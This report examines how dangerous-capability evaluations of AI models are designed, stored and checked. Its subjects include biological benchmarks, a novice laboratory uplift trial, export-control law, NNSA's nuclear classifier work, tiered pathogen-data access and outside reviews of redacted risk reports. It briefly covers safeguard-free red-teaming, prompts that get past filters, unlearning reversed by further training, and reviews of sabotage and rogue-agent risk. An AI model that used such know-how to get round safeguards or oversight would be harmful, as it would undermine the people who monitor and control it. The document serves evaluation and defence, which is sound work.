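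A multiple-choice format prevents the model from writing a dangerous protocol, but someone still has to write the question and the correct answer, and the file containing them may be export-controlled even before the test is run.

A grading program can hide output by reading the model's full answer and showing staff only a score. A foreign engineer can then work with the scores without receiving the answers. The answers should also stay in the United States, because sending controlled ones abroad is usually an export, whoever receives them. The company still holds the text, so hiding it from staff does not help where possession is an offense. The program might also accept invented dose figures like those human reviewers caught in Claude Mythos 5.1's answers, so experts who can lawfully read the output should check a sample of the grades.

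### WMDP, a test designed for publication

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released a large public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Developers' own tests were mostly private, and the team wanted one that any researcher could use to measure dangerous knowledge and to study "unlearning", the attempt to remove that knowledge from a model. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

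The writers tried to avoid publishing dangerous information by asking about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. The team then immediately removed any question that subject experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. Finally, outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with the ITAR and the EAR.

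Li's team removed 122 sensitive biology questions. The paper does not separate questions that export law might restrict from those an expert thought too dangerous, so it is weak evidence of how often a carefully written test contains controlled information. The legal review it describes concerned publication. A team that copies the method should classify questions before foreign experts check them, because an expert who checks a controlled question has already received it. This would matter for a group like Li's, which included people at institutions in Australia, India, Israel and Japan.

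Li and colleagues kept the 122 questions as a private check on the public ones. They tested two models before and after unlearning, and each model's scores on the two sets were similar. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones, but two models are a small sample. Both sets were also multiple choice, so the comparison cannot show that either set predicts what someone could do with the model in a laboratory.

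The scoring method produces almost no dangerous output, because software checks only which of four letters the model assigns the highest probability. The model writes no explanation, so the score does not measure whether it would give a user the information in a helpful form.

High scores are now common. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.6 percent in biology and 59.7 percent in chemistry, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored highest among the open models compared in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), with 86.4 percent in biology and 76.5 percent in chemistry. Li and colleagues warned that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put the facts together. Some models may also have memorized the open-access papers behind many of the biology questions.

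Low scores are more informative, since a model that cannot recognize the right answer probably lacks the knowledge. But they offer little reassurance about an open model whose developer has used unlearning. When Li and colleagues trained one such model further on text about hacking, its score on the hacking questions recovered.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports such a test well. It uses the chemistry questions to assess a new model and states that higher accuracy does not by itself show a practical ability to make chemical weapons.

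### The Virology Capabilities Test and its restricted release

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) tests whether a model can help with experiments that have gone wrong. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A model can answer in its own words or choose from a list.

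SecureBio excluded a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining questions cover methods that researchers use every day, although many of those methods could also help someone misuse a virus.

Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Each reference answer represents the agreement of a few virologists, and SecureBio concluded that models are better than individual experts at finding that consensus. SecureBio also noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, so part of the gap may come from debatable answers.

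Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative than WMDP, whose questions often reminded them of a science quiz. The virology questions require practical knowledge that textbooks leave out and that a beginner who gets stuck would need.

SecureBio restricted access to the questions. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology can get the dataset. The forum also supported a set of about 1,000 questions on bacterial threats, and was withholding it until reviewers had assessed whether publication would be dangerous.

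Restricted release helps keep the questions out of training data and away from people who might misuse them, but the EAR's exclusion for published information, which can cover WMDP's public questions, then doesn't apply. If a restricted answer contains know-how specific to a listed virus, each organization that receives the dataset has to consider who on its staff may see it. Most questions should fall outside export controls because the dataset focuses on standard methods.

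### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

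The participants worked with a harmless virus carrying a fluorescent marker, so the trial could measure hands-on skill without creating a dangerous pathogen. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block risky requests. An ethics board approved the plan, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results before authorizing publication. The Frontier Model Forum had described the advisory board as independent, but the forum and the trial's other funder each had a representative on it.

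Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. In 21 of the 22 smaller steps the team tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it.

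In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, where a value below 1 would mean AI makes success less likely.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than for no effect. The team had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models it used are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

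The design removed some obstacles that a real attacker would face and added others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. They also worked on separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and might be more determined than a paid volunteer.

### Do proxy tests misjudge the danger?

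Critics of proxy tests can cite the contrast between the virology test and the laboratory trial. OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists on written questions. It was also one of the models available in the trial, but novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Models often gave the novices incorrect genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

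Proxies can also underestimate the danger. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, may be able to do things with specialized biological software that neither can do alone. Testing each separately would miss this. Leaving the most hazardous material out of a test for safety has a similar effect, because the test cannot measure what a model knows about that material.

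Small design choices can also affect a test's results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based work, gave novices the published paper behind one virology problem. The study acknowledges that this probably reduced the measured benefit of AI, because finding the paper is part of what a model could help with.

The main argument for proxies is that a full test would create the hazard it was meant to measure, by producing detailed instructions for a weapon and an expert's opinion on whether they work. While NIST was revising its draft advice on preventing misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the agency to discourage developers more strongly from "close-match" tasks that involve making dangerous, transmissible biological agents. Close-match tasks are those that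 closely resemble the real activity.

Even a detailed written test would leave doubt about whether the instructions worked. To remove that doubt, someone would have to make the agent, which could be a crime. Every lawful test is therefore a proxy to some extent, and the developer has to choose how closely it should resemble the real activity.

There is a convincing case for keeping tests on contagious pathogens well short of the real activity, because one leaked file could contribute to harm that far outweighs the benefit of a more accurate score. The case is weaker for written tests on less catastrophic topics. A few authorized experts could read the answers on a secure system, and the developer would learn much more than from a multiple-choice test.

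Developers can also act without proof of danger. Ho and Berg found that the biological tests of 2025 gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger. If a high proxy score is enough to trigger stronger safeguards, a closer test may add little except hazardous material. However, those safeguards may make a model refuse harmless questions from legitimate researchers. A closer test is easier to justify when it might let a developer relax the safeguards, or when the proxies give conflicting results.

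This approach works only if the developer commits to it before seeing the scores. A company in a hurry to release a model could otherwise treat a low score as reassuring and dismiss a high one as unrealistic.

### Working through a biological test

A US developer plans to release a model in four weeks. Its engineers must decide whether the filter on biological requests should also block advice on troubleshooting failed experiments. They agree to extend the filter if the model does better, by a set margin, than a group of biology graduates using a search engine.

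Under the first plan, testers would ask the model for complete instructions for producing a virus on the Commerce Control List, and a virologist would correct its answers. If the model did well, the team would end up with a nearly usable protocol, the virologist's corrections, an answer key with unpublished advice, and a list of prompts that got past the safeguards.

US weapons statutes should not prevent the test, since the team would handle only text and nobody involved is planning an attack. Anyone in the company's London office who opened a transcript would need a reasonable excuse under UK terrorism law. Nobody there needs to see the transcripts, so the team decides not to send them.

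The answer key and the corrections probably fall under the EAR, but the scores do not. Answers to the planned questions about modifying the virus to resist treatment could fall under the ITAR.

The virologist, a Canadian citizen in Boston, can read the EAR-controlled files without a license. The engineer who would repair the filter is a Singaporean citizen in Singapore and would need a license, which might not arrive before the release.

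The team therefore replaces the listed virus with a harmless one that researchers handle in similar ways, and the full protocol with short questions about failed experiments. Every reference answer cites a published paper. A grading program sends the engineer a score and a general label for each mistake, but not the model's answers.

The team then checks the new design from the beginning. The answer key should no longer be export-controlled because all of it is public. The model might still mention the listed virus in a written answer, so the engineer will not receive the transcripts until someone has classified them.

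To check whether the harmless virus is a fair substitute for the listed one, the team also writes 30 multiple-choice questions about the listed virus. Only the virologist and US persons in the United States will read them. If the model's scores on the two sets of questions differ widely, the team will not rely on the harmless virus.

The team drops the questions about modifying the virus. The Canadian virologist would need State Department authorization to read the answers, and the company cannot describe those answers in an application before the model has written them. The company would extend the filter anyway if the model scored high on the other questions. If the model scores poorly, the dropped questions will matter more, and the company can ask CAISI whether it would run them.

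Testers will stop a session if the model starts discussing how to modify the listed virus or gives details about producing it. They will lock the transcript and contact the person responsible for classification, without describing the answer to colleagues. Otherwise the test ends after 200 prompts, even if the results are interesting.

The model outscores the graduates by more than the agreed margin, and its scores on the harmless and listed viruses are similar. The company extends the filter before release without ever asking the model for complete instructions. It records which questions it dropped and that the test did not measure hands-on skill, access to a laboratory or a beginner's ability to notice a wrong answer.

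## How is restricted test material stored and shared with approved people?

An organization that holds export-controlled information normally uses a technology control plan to set out who may see it and how. Universities have long used these plans, and an AI developer could adapt one for its test files. A plan does not replace an export license or make it lawful to keep CSAM. Nuclear weapons data and some dangerous biological data need stricter arrangements, in which a government agency or an outside body decides who gets access.

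### The parts of a technology control plan

Export regulations leave most of the details to the organization. According to the University of South Alabama, a plan under the EAR should contain at least six elements: institutional commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and self-evaluation with audits. The ITAR specify few exact measures. The University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) publishes unusually specific rules. Before any controlled work begins, its compliance office must approve each plan, and everyone on the project must complete training and sign the plan.

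Marking comes first, because people can't protect a file they don't know is controlled. Michigan State University's *Technology Control Plans* requires each plan to describe how staff will mark controlled items, and the plan applies from the day the university receives or creates the material until the day the material is disposed of. UMass extends its controls to copies and to anything derived from the original. In an AI evaluation, a grading spreadsheet that quotes a controlled sentence from a transcript therefore needs the same label as the transcript. A good label would name the regulation that applies and the person who classified the file, because a colleague who sees only "Confidential" can't tell whether a British engineer may open it.

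Personnel screening extends beyond researchers. Michigan State verifies the citizenship of everyone with access, including administrative staff, and checks their names against sanctions lists. UMass gives administrator accounts only to US citizens and permanent residents, since an administrator can often open any file on a system. Organizations need checking too. Berkeley Lab screens the other parties to an export and takes extra care with Chinese universities, using a public database of their military links.

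Restricted material can be kept in a dedicated room. The University of Pittsburgh may confine a project to laboratory areas that outsiders cannot enter or see into, and in high-risk cases it tells the campus police where the sensitive material is. Michigan State also requires staff to discuss controlled information only in secure areas. Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans* adds procedures for visitors and international travel.

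UMass keeps an inventory of every computer that may store or process the controlled data and bars all others, including phones and personal laptops. It encrypts the data, prohibits sending it by unencrypted email and gives each user a separate login. An organization can also refuse some material. Berkeley Lab's *Controlled and Prohibited Information Categories* (2021) bans classified information and certain unclassified nuclear information from the laboratory. A small testing nonprofit could similarly accept only material that its whole staff may read.

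UMass logs what administrators do on sensitive systems, including who did it and when. It keeps system logs for 90 days, which would be too short for an AI developer. US export rules generally require companies to keep export records for five years, and an investigator may ask long after a test whether a foreign engineer opened a particular transcript.

AI evaluations may also need a different audit timetable. UMass audits its plans at least once a year, and Michigan State contacts the lead researcher when a plan has gone more than 12 months without changes. An AI evaluation can begin and end between two annual audits, so auditing each test as it closes would make more sense, while the team still remembers where it stored everything.

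At the end of a project, UMass returns the data to the sponsor or destroys it by shredding paper and wiping or physically destroying drives. A developer also has to keep enough evidence to explain its safety decision. It could keep the scores, the access log and a record of what it destroyed, and keep a transcript only if someone still needs to study the failure.

### What AI testing adds

Just Security recommends that AI laboratories adopt technology control plans that include comprehensive logging of how employees use internal models. This is sensible, but the article gives no example of a laboratory that has tried it, and three features of AI testing make it hard for laboratories to copy a university's plan.

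University researchers often know in advance which data is controlled, because a sponsor supplied it or the project's subject makes it obvious, but red teamers may not know until they have read the model's answer. The developer could treat the whole session as controlled from the start, admit only people who could lawfully see the worst plausible answer, and release parts of the transcript after a specialist has classified them. This prevents accidental exports, but engineers without authorization have to wait for the specialist.

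Software also copies transcripts without anyone deciding to share them. One answer may end up in the chat history, a misuse-monitoring system, a crash report, a backup and the records of a second model that graded it. Outside companies with staff in several countries may run some of those systems. A developer that deletes the main transcript may therefore miss the other copies. It needs an inventory like the one at UMass, but the inventory should cover where the software sends each answer as well as which computers people use.

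A log that contains the model's answers is another copy of the restricted material and needs the same protection as the transcript. A separate access log that records who opened which file and when is safer because security staff can investigate without reading the answers. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, suggest watching such records for unusual behavior, such as a sudden surge in downloads or a login from an unexpected country. They note that this produces false alarms unless the organization knows what normal use looks like.

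Restricting access to stored files isn't enough for internal "helpful-only" models, which have fewer safeguards, because anyone who can prompt one can generate new controlled information. A plan for such a model should therefore list who may use it as well as who may read its transcripts. Just Security argues that a plan can reduce the legal risk without excluding foreign employees, but that depends on the plan's controls. A log would show that the model had given a foreign employee controlled information, but only after the export had happened. A filter on sensitive subjects could prevent some of these exports, and the developer could switch it off for authorized testers.

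### Rooms, remote desktops, enclaves and contractors

The main ways of giving people access differ in what they prevent and what they cost.

| Arrangement | What it mainly prevents | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site room | Onlookers and unnoticed copying | Travel, supervision and fewer available experts | Visitors can remember and repeat what they read |
| Isolated computer | Theft over a network | Manual updates and no remote monitoring | Someone can copy files to a portable drive |
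| Managed remote desktop | Downloading files to the user's own computer | Staff to run the system and check what leaves it | Users can photograph the screen |
| Secure enclave | The computer's operator reading the data | Specialized hardware and difficult integration | Approved users may still misuse what they see |
| Contractor that returns only scores | The developer's staff reading the raw material | Fees, and less detail for fixing failures | The contractor's staff need permission to read it |

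An isolated computer is better for storing an answer key than for running a full evaluation, because it cannot reach a model hosted elsewhere. It can also be harder to supervise. UMass sometimes disconnects computers from its network, but then it cannot monitor them and has to inspect them at the next audit.

A managed remote desktop lets users view files that stay on the organization's computers, but export law still applies to what they read. Health researchers use a stricter version called a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and staff check the results before releasing them. Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY, which researchers in England use to study health records, as evidence that this works for many users, but they caution that such systems have not yet handled large-scale AI training.

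A secure enclave is hardware that processes data its operator cannot read. It could let a developer run an evaluation on rented computers without showing the questions to the cloud company's administrators. Many academic researchers lack this hardware, and Bloomfield and colleagues think it may be very difficult or impossible to keep sensitive data hidden throughout a research project. A company would also need legal advice on whether the export exemption for encrypted information still covers data that an enclave decrypts for processing.

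A specialist contractor could write the questions, run the model, read the answers and send the developer only the scores. This would work well for routine checks that a safeguard still works, but less well after a failure, because an engineer usually needs to know what the model wrote to fix the problem. The contractor could describe the type of mistake without quoting the answer, though a detailed description may itself be controlled. Using a contractor doesn't help with CSAM, since the contractor would be committing the offense instead of the developer.

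### What developers and government testers have disclosed

Developers publish more about what their tests measured than about who stored the results. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some used a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic recruited the participants through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded the plans. The institute does not say who kept the plans afterward or whether Anthropic's own staff also read them.

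In another of Anthropic's tests, the company and its contractor shared more than scores. Anthropic's 2025 report on its Claude 4 models describes computational biology tasks developed with the British firm Faculty. Anthropic staff and Faculty specialists both read the transcripts by hand. They noticed that models could score very highly by recalling published results on some tasks that were supposed to require fresh analysis. Scores alone might not have revealed this. For a separate test, an outside bioengineering expert spent two days questioning several "helpful-only" versions and wrote Anthropic a detailed report.

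Less is known about how government testers store and share restricted material. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* states that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards. Microsoft agreed to develop shared datasets and testing procedures with US government scientists, and signed a similar agreement with UK AISI. Both institutes probably need secure storage, because models with reduced safeguards are more likely to write something dangerous. The Reuters article does not describe how either institute stores the outputs or which staff may read them.

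### The nuclear partnership

Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons requires a different arrangement because a developer's staff are generally not allowed to see the information needed to check the answers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has the specialists and secure computers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. A pilot program with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not publish the findings.

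Testing in a government facility also reduces the "born secret" problem. If a model writes something that counts as nuclear weapons data, the answer appears on a computer approved for such data, in front of people with clearances.

After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

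Anthropic explains that NNSA had to keep some information classified, while the company had to protect its users' data. They therefore tested the classifier on invented conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate test prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of test prompts as more than 300. Anthropic ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

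| Material | Anthropic | NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| List of warning signs | Could read it | Wrote it |
| Invented prompts and the classifier's labels | Could read them | Could read the results and check the labels |
| Information that NNSA kept classified | Could not read it | Could read it |
| Real users' conversations | Held them | Did not receive them for this work |
| Full records of NNSA's red teaming | Probably could not read all of them | Could read them |

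The last row is partly an inference. Anthropic has confirmed that NNSA withheld classified information, but it has not said which test records its staff could read or whether any staff had clearances.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Those figures imply that almost three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons and only around 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags two or three percent of harmless conversations could easily flag none in a sample that small. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic corrected these errors by reviewing related conversations together for more context. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running.

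This arrangement let a company act on secret knowledge without receiving the secrets, but outsiders have to trust NNSA's list. Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, a Romanian report on interviews by Wired, quotes Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, who supported the partnership but warned that it places a lot of trust in the people who decide what the classifier should cover. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to such important security information. NNSA's decision to share a readable list but withhold the classified details partly answers her objection, although the list still reveals something about what the government considers dangerous.

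Developers also depend on the government's willingness to keep working with them. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reported that the Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of Claude. It is unclear whether the nuclear tests continued.

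In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, for nuclear weapons data up to the secret level (NNSA, 2026). A system like this could make it easier to test several companies' models in one approved place, but the announcement was about NNSA's general computing needs, not AI evaluations.

### A proposal for tiered access to pathogen data

In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed restricting a small part of the data that developers could use to train biological AI models. The restrictions would apply before the data spreads and leave most biology data open. They would assign data to one of five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what a model could learn from it.

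| Level | Data it covers | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Most biological data | Open | None required |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access | Access logs, download limits and checks for unusual behavior |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or evade detection | Users with verified identities | The same, plus physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
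| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approval for a particular use | Trusted research environments |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity | Screening before access | The strictest environments, with facial recognition |

The proposal would apply only to newly created data, since data that people have already copied is much harder to withdraw. The researcher planning to collect the data would classify it first, ideally with a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body.

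To use restricted data, a researcher would need an approved identity and institution, and a project that serves the public interest and has no malicious or unduly dangerous aims. Data at the two highest levels would stay in the trusted research environment. Reviewers would check results before researchers could take them out, and researchers could not take out the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data.

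Some evidence suggests that restricting data limits what models learn. Developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, and it performed poorly on tasks about human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on sequences from those viruses, it became better at predicting them. A determined user could undo the exclusion in the same way if the data remained available. The higher tiers, though, assume that models need experimental data about what a virus does. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and the group accepts that the tiers would need revision if models generally do not need experimental data.

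Delay is another risk. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health have taken months to review requests for human genetic data, and that researchers found some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. The proposed deadlines and appeals are meant to prevent this, but they would need money and staff, as would secure computers powerful enough to train AI models. The group wants Congress to fund a shared system so that small laboratories can comply. It would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak.

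An evaluation team could use the tiers for its own files, but they might understate the risk of a short transcript. The tiers measure how much a dataset would help train a biological model, and a transcript that is useless for training may still tell a person how to do something dangerous.

### How IBBIS shares data from the DNA-screening study

A tiered system is already in use for one sensitive dataset. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI protein design software to rewrite proteins of concern and tested whether gene-synthesis companies' screening would still detect them. Thousands of the altered versions got past existing screening. The team then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to improve the screening software.

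Other scientists need the data to check the result and improve screening, but the same data could show someone which altered sequences escaped detection. The team therefore published the paper in *Science* and gave control of the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

IBBIS decides who gets access. Applicants must state who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material, and reviewers consider whether the person and purpose are legitimate. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard, so a researcher who needs only a summary does not receive the software used to generate the sequences. Approved users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous, and for another organization to take over if IBBIS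 closes.

Because IBBIS makes these decisions, the researchers do not have to judge requests from their own critics or competitors. The system also needs no new legislation, whereas Congress would have to create the Pathogen Data Board. But IBBIS controls only what researchers choose to give it. A US laboratory that used the same system for controlled test material would still have to follow export law for the transfer to Geneva and for each approved applicant.

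## How can outside reviewers check results they may not read?

Outsiders can check a secret test through someone who may lawfully read it. They can also check related material, such as the scores, the grading procedure and the developer's earlier claims. Several AI companies have let outside organizations examine unpublished evidence. The best-documented cases concern whether a model might act against its developer and provide little evidence about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

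### What a reader of a system card can verify

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 may help people make known chemical or biological weapons but cannot replace the experts needed for new ones. It published scores to support these conclusions but withheld the tasks and the model's answers. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. In the test of evading DNA screening, the model met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens.

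A reader can compare these numbers with Anthropic's thresholds and with the scores of earlier models, but can't tell whether the grading was right or whether an answer that scored 0.81 would help an attacker. Anthropic itself doubts the DNA test because the automatic grader may reject workable approaches and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus, a weakness outsiders know about only from Anthropic's disclosure.

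The conclusion about new weapons is harder to check because it depends on expert judgment. Anthropic cites the model's lack of original ideas, its poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Without the transcripts, an outside biologist can't tell whether a typical mistake would ruin a weapons project or delay it by an afternoon. In June, Anthropic called the same conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, so a modest disagreement about the transcripts could change the conclusion.

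In a review for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Berg judged that readers could clearly interpret the reported results of only one kind of biological test, automatically graded question sets, usually because sample questions are public. Such question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the more realistic tests, in which experts spend hours with a model.

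Readers can also notice when a developer changes a threshold, and debate whether the change was reasonable, without seeing any transcripts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic once applied its threshold for new weapons to any AI that could give threat actors significant help. A model now reaches the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may provide significant help but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold.

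### Five kinds of outside check

The table runs roughly from the weakest check to the strongest.

| Check | What the reviewer sees | Who chooses the reviewer | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary or redacted report | Only what the developer publishes | Nobody; anyone can read it | The same as the reviewer |
| Written attestation | Depends on the signer's access | Usually the developer | That the signer vouches for a stated fact |
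| Review by an approved third party | The unredacted report and answers to questions | Usually the developer | The reviewer's conclusions, without sensitive details |
| Test by UK AISI or CAISI | The model, and whatever the testers get it to produce | The government picks the testers, but the developer grants access | What the government and the developer release |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | Internal systems and perhaps raw records | The developer and the evaluator's employer | Findings without the details that the company needs to protect |

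A company's summary of its own report adds no evidence. Anthropic's website, for example, summarizes the system card for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and refers readers to the full document. A redacted report at least lets outsiders examine the argument. *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's protections against CBRN misuse but omits proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and unfinished analysis. Anthropic went further in its February 2026 Risk Report and withheld an entire appendix, including its title.

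A report can also omit a problem that the developer has not noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered these platforms when it wrote its February report, so even someone who had read the unredacted version would probably have missed the gap. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", although its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read.

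An attestation is a signed statement about material that the public can't see. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, included one in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had no other redacted information important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR knows that the published reasoning is close to the full reasoning.

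METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 came with a less formal attestation. Sato, who works at METR, listed what the public text left out: details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He wrote that none of this affected the conclusions, and that METR had not intended the publication as robust formal oversight. A list like this is more useful than a bare assurance because readers can judge which omissions might matter. But an attestation is limited by what the signer had access to, and readers have no way to discover a signer's honest mistake.

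### Reviewers with access to unpublished evidence

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, in 2025, concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR obtained more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation, and both organizations revised their documents several times (METR, 2025).

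Anthropic used a similar process for Claude Opus 4.6. It said it redacted text from its *Sabotage Risk Report* if publication would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. METR received the unredacted report and published its view of the redactions with its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The review found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

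A reviewer chosen by the developer can still reach an unwelcome conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew partly on evidence from METR's previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of the report it had reviewed then, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. METR also tried to mark every place where unpublished evidence had influenced its view, which tells readers where they are relying on trust.

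These reviews show that the method can work, but none of them dealt with chemical or biological weapons. METR needed only Anthropic's permission to read the redacted passages, but that permission would not be enough for a foreign reviewer if the passages contained ITAR technical data.

The choice of reviewer matters as much as access, since a company that picks its own reviewers could avoid the critics it fears most. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has separate sections on selecting reviewers and giving them access. When The Next Web covered the August report, the Trust had not requested a review of it.

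### Government testers and embedded evaluators

UK AISI and CAISI can avoid some of these problems by running their own tests. They don't need the developer's answer key if they write one themselves, and they see the model's answers directly. A result that matches the developer's is stronger evidence than a second reading of the developer's transcripts. But it does not show that the developer graded its own test correctly, because the two tests may measure different things.

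Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from UK AISI, which tested the model's hacking abilities on simulated networks. OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that UK AISI had also tested its safeguards against biological misuse and had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The public usually learns much less than the testers do. OpenAI wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it publishes outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice largely to the company.

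CAISI and UK AISI both depend on the developer for access before a model is released, as UK AISI discovered with Mythos 5.1. CAISI can give an ITAR-controlled test to a team of US citizens, but most of UK AISI's staff would need authorization to see it.
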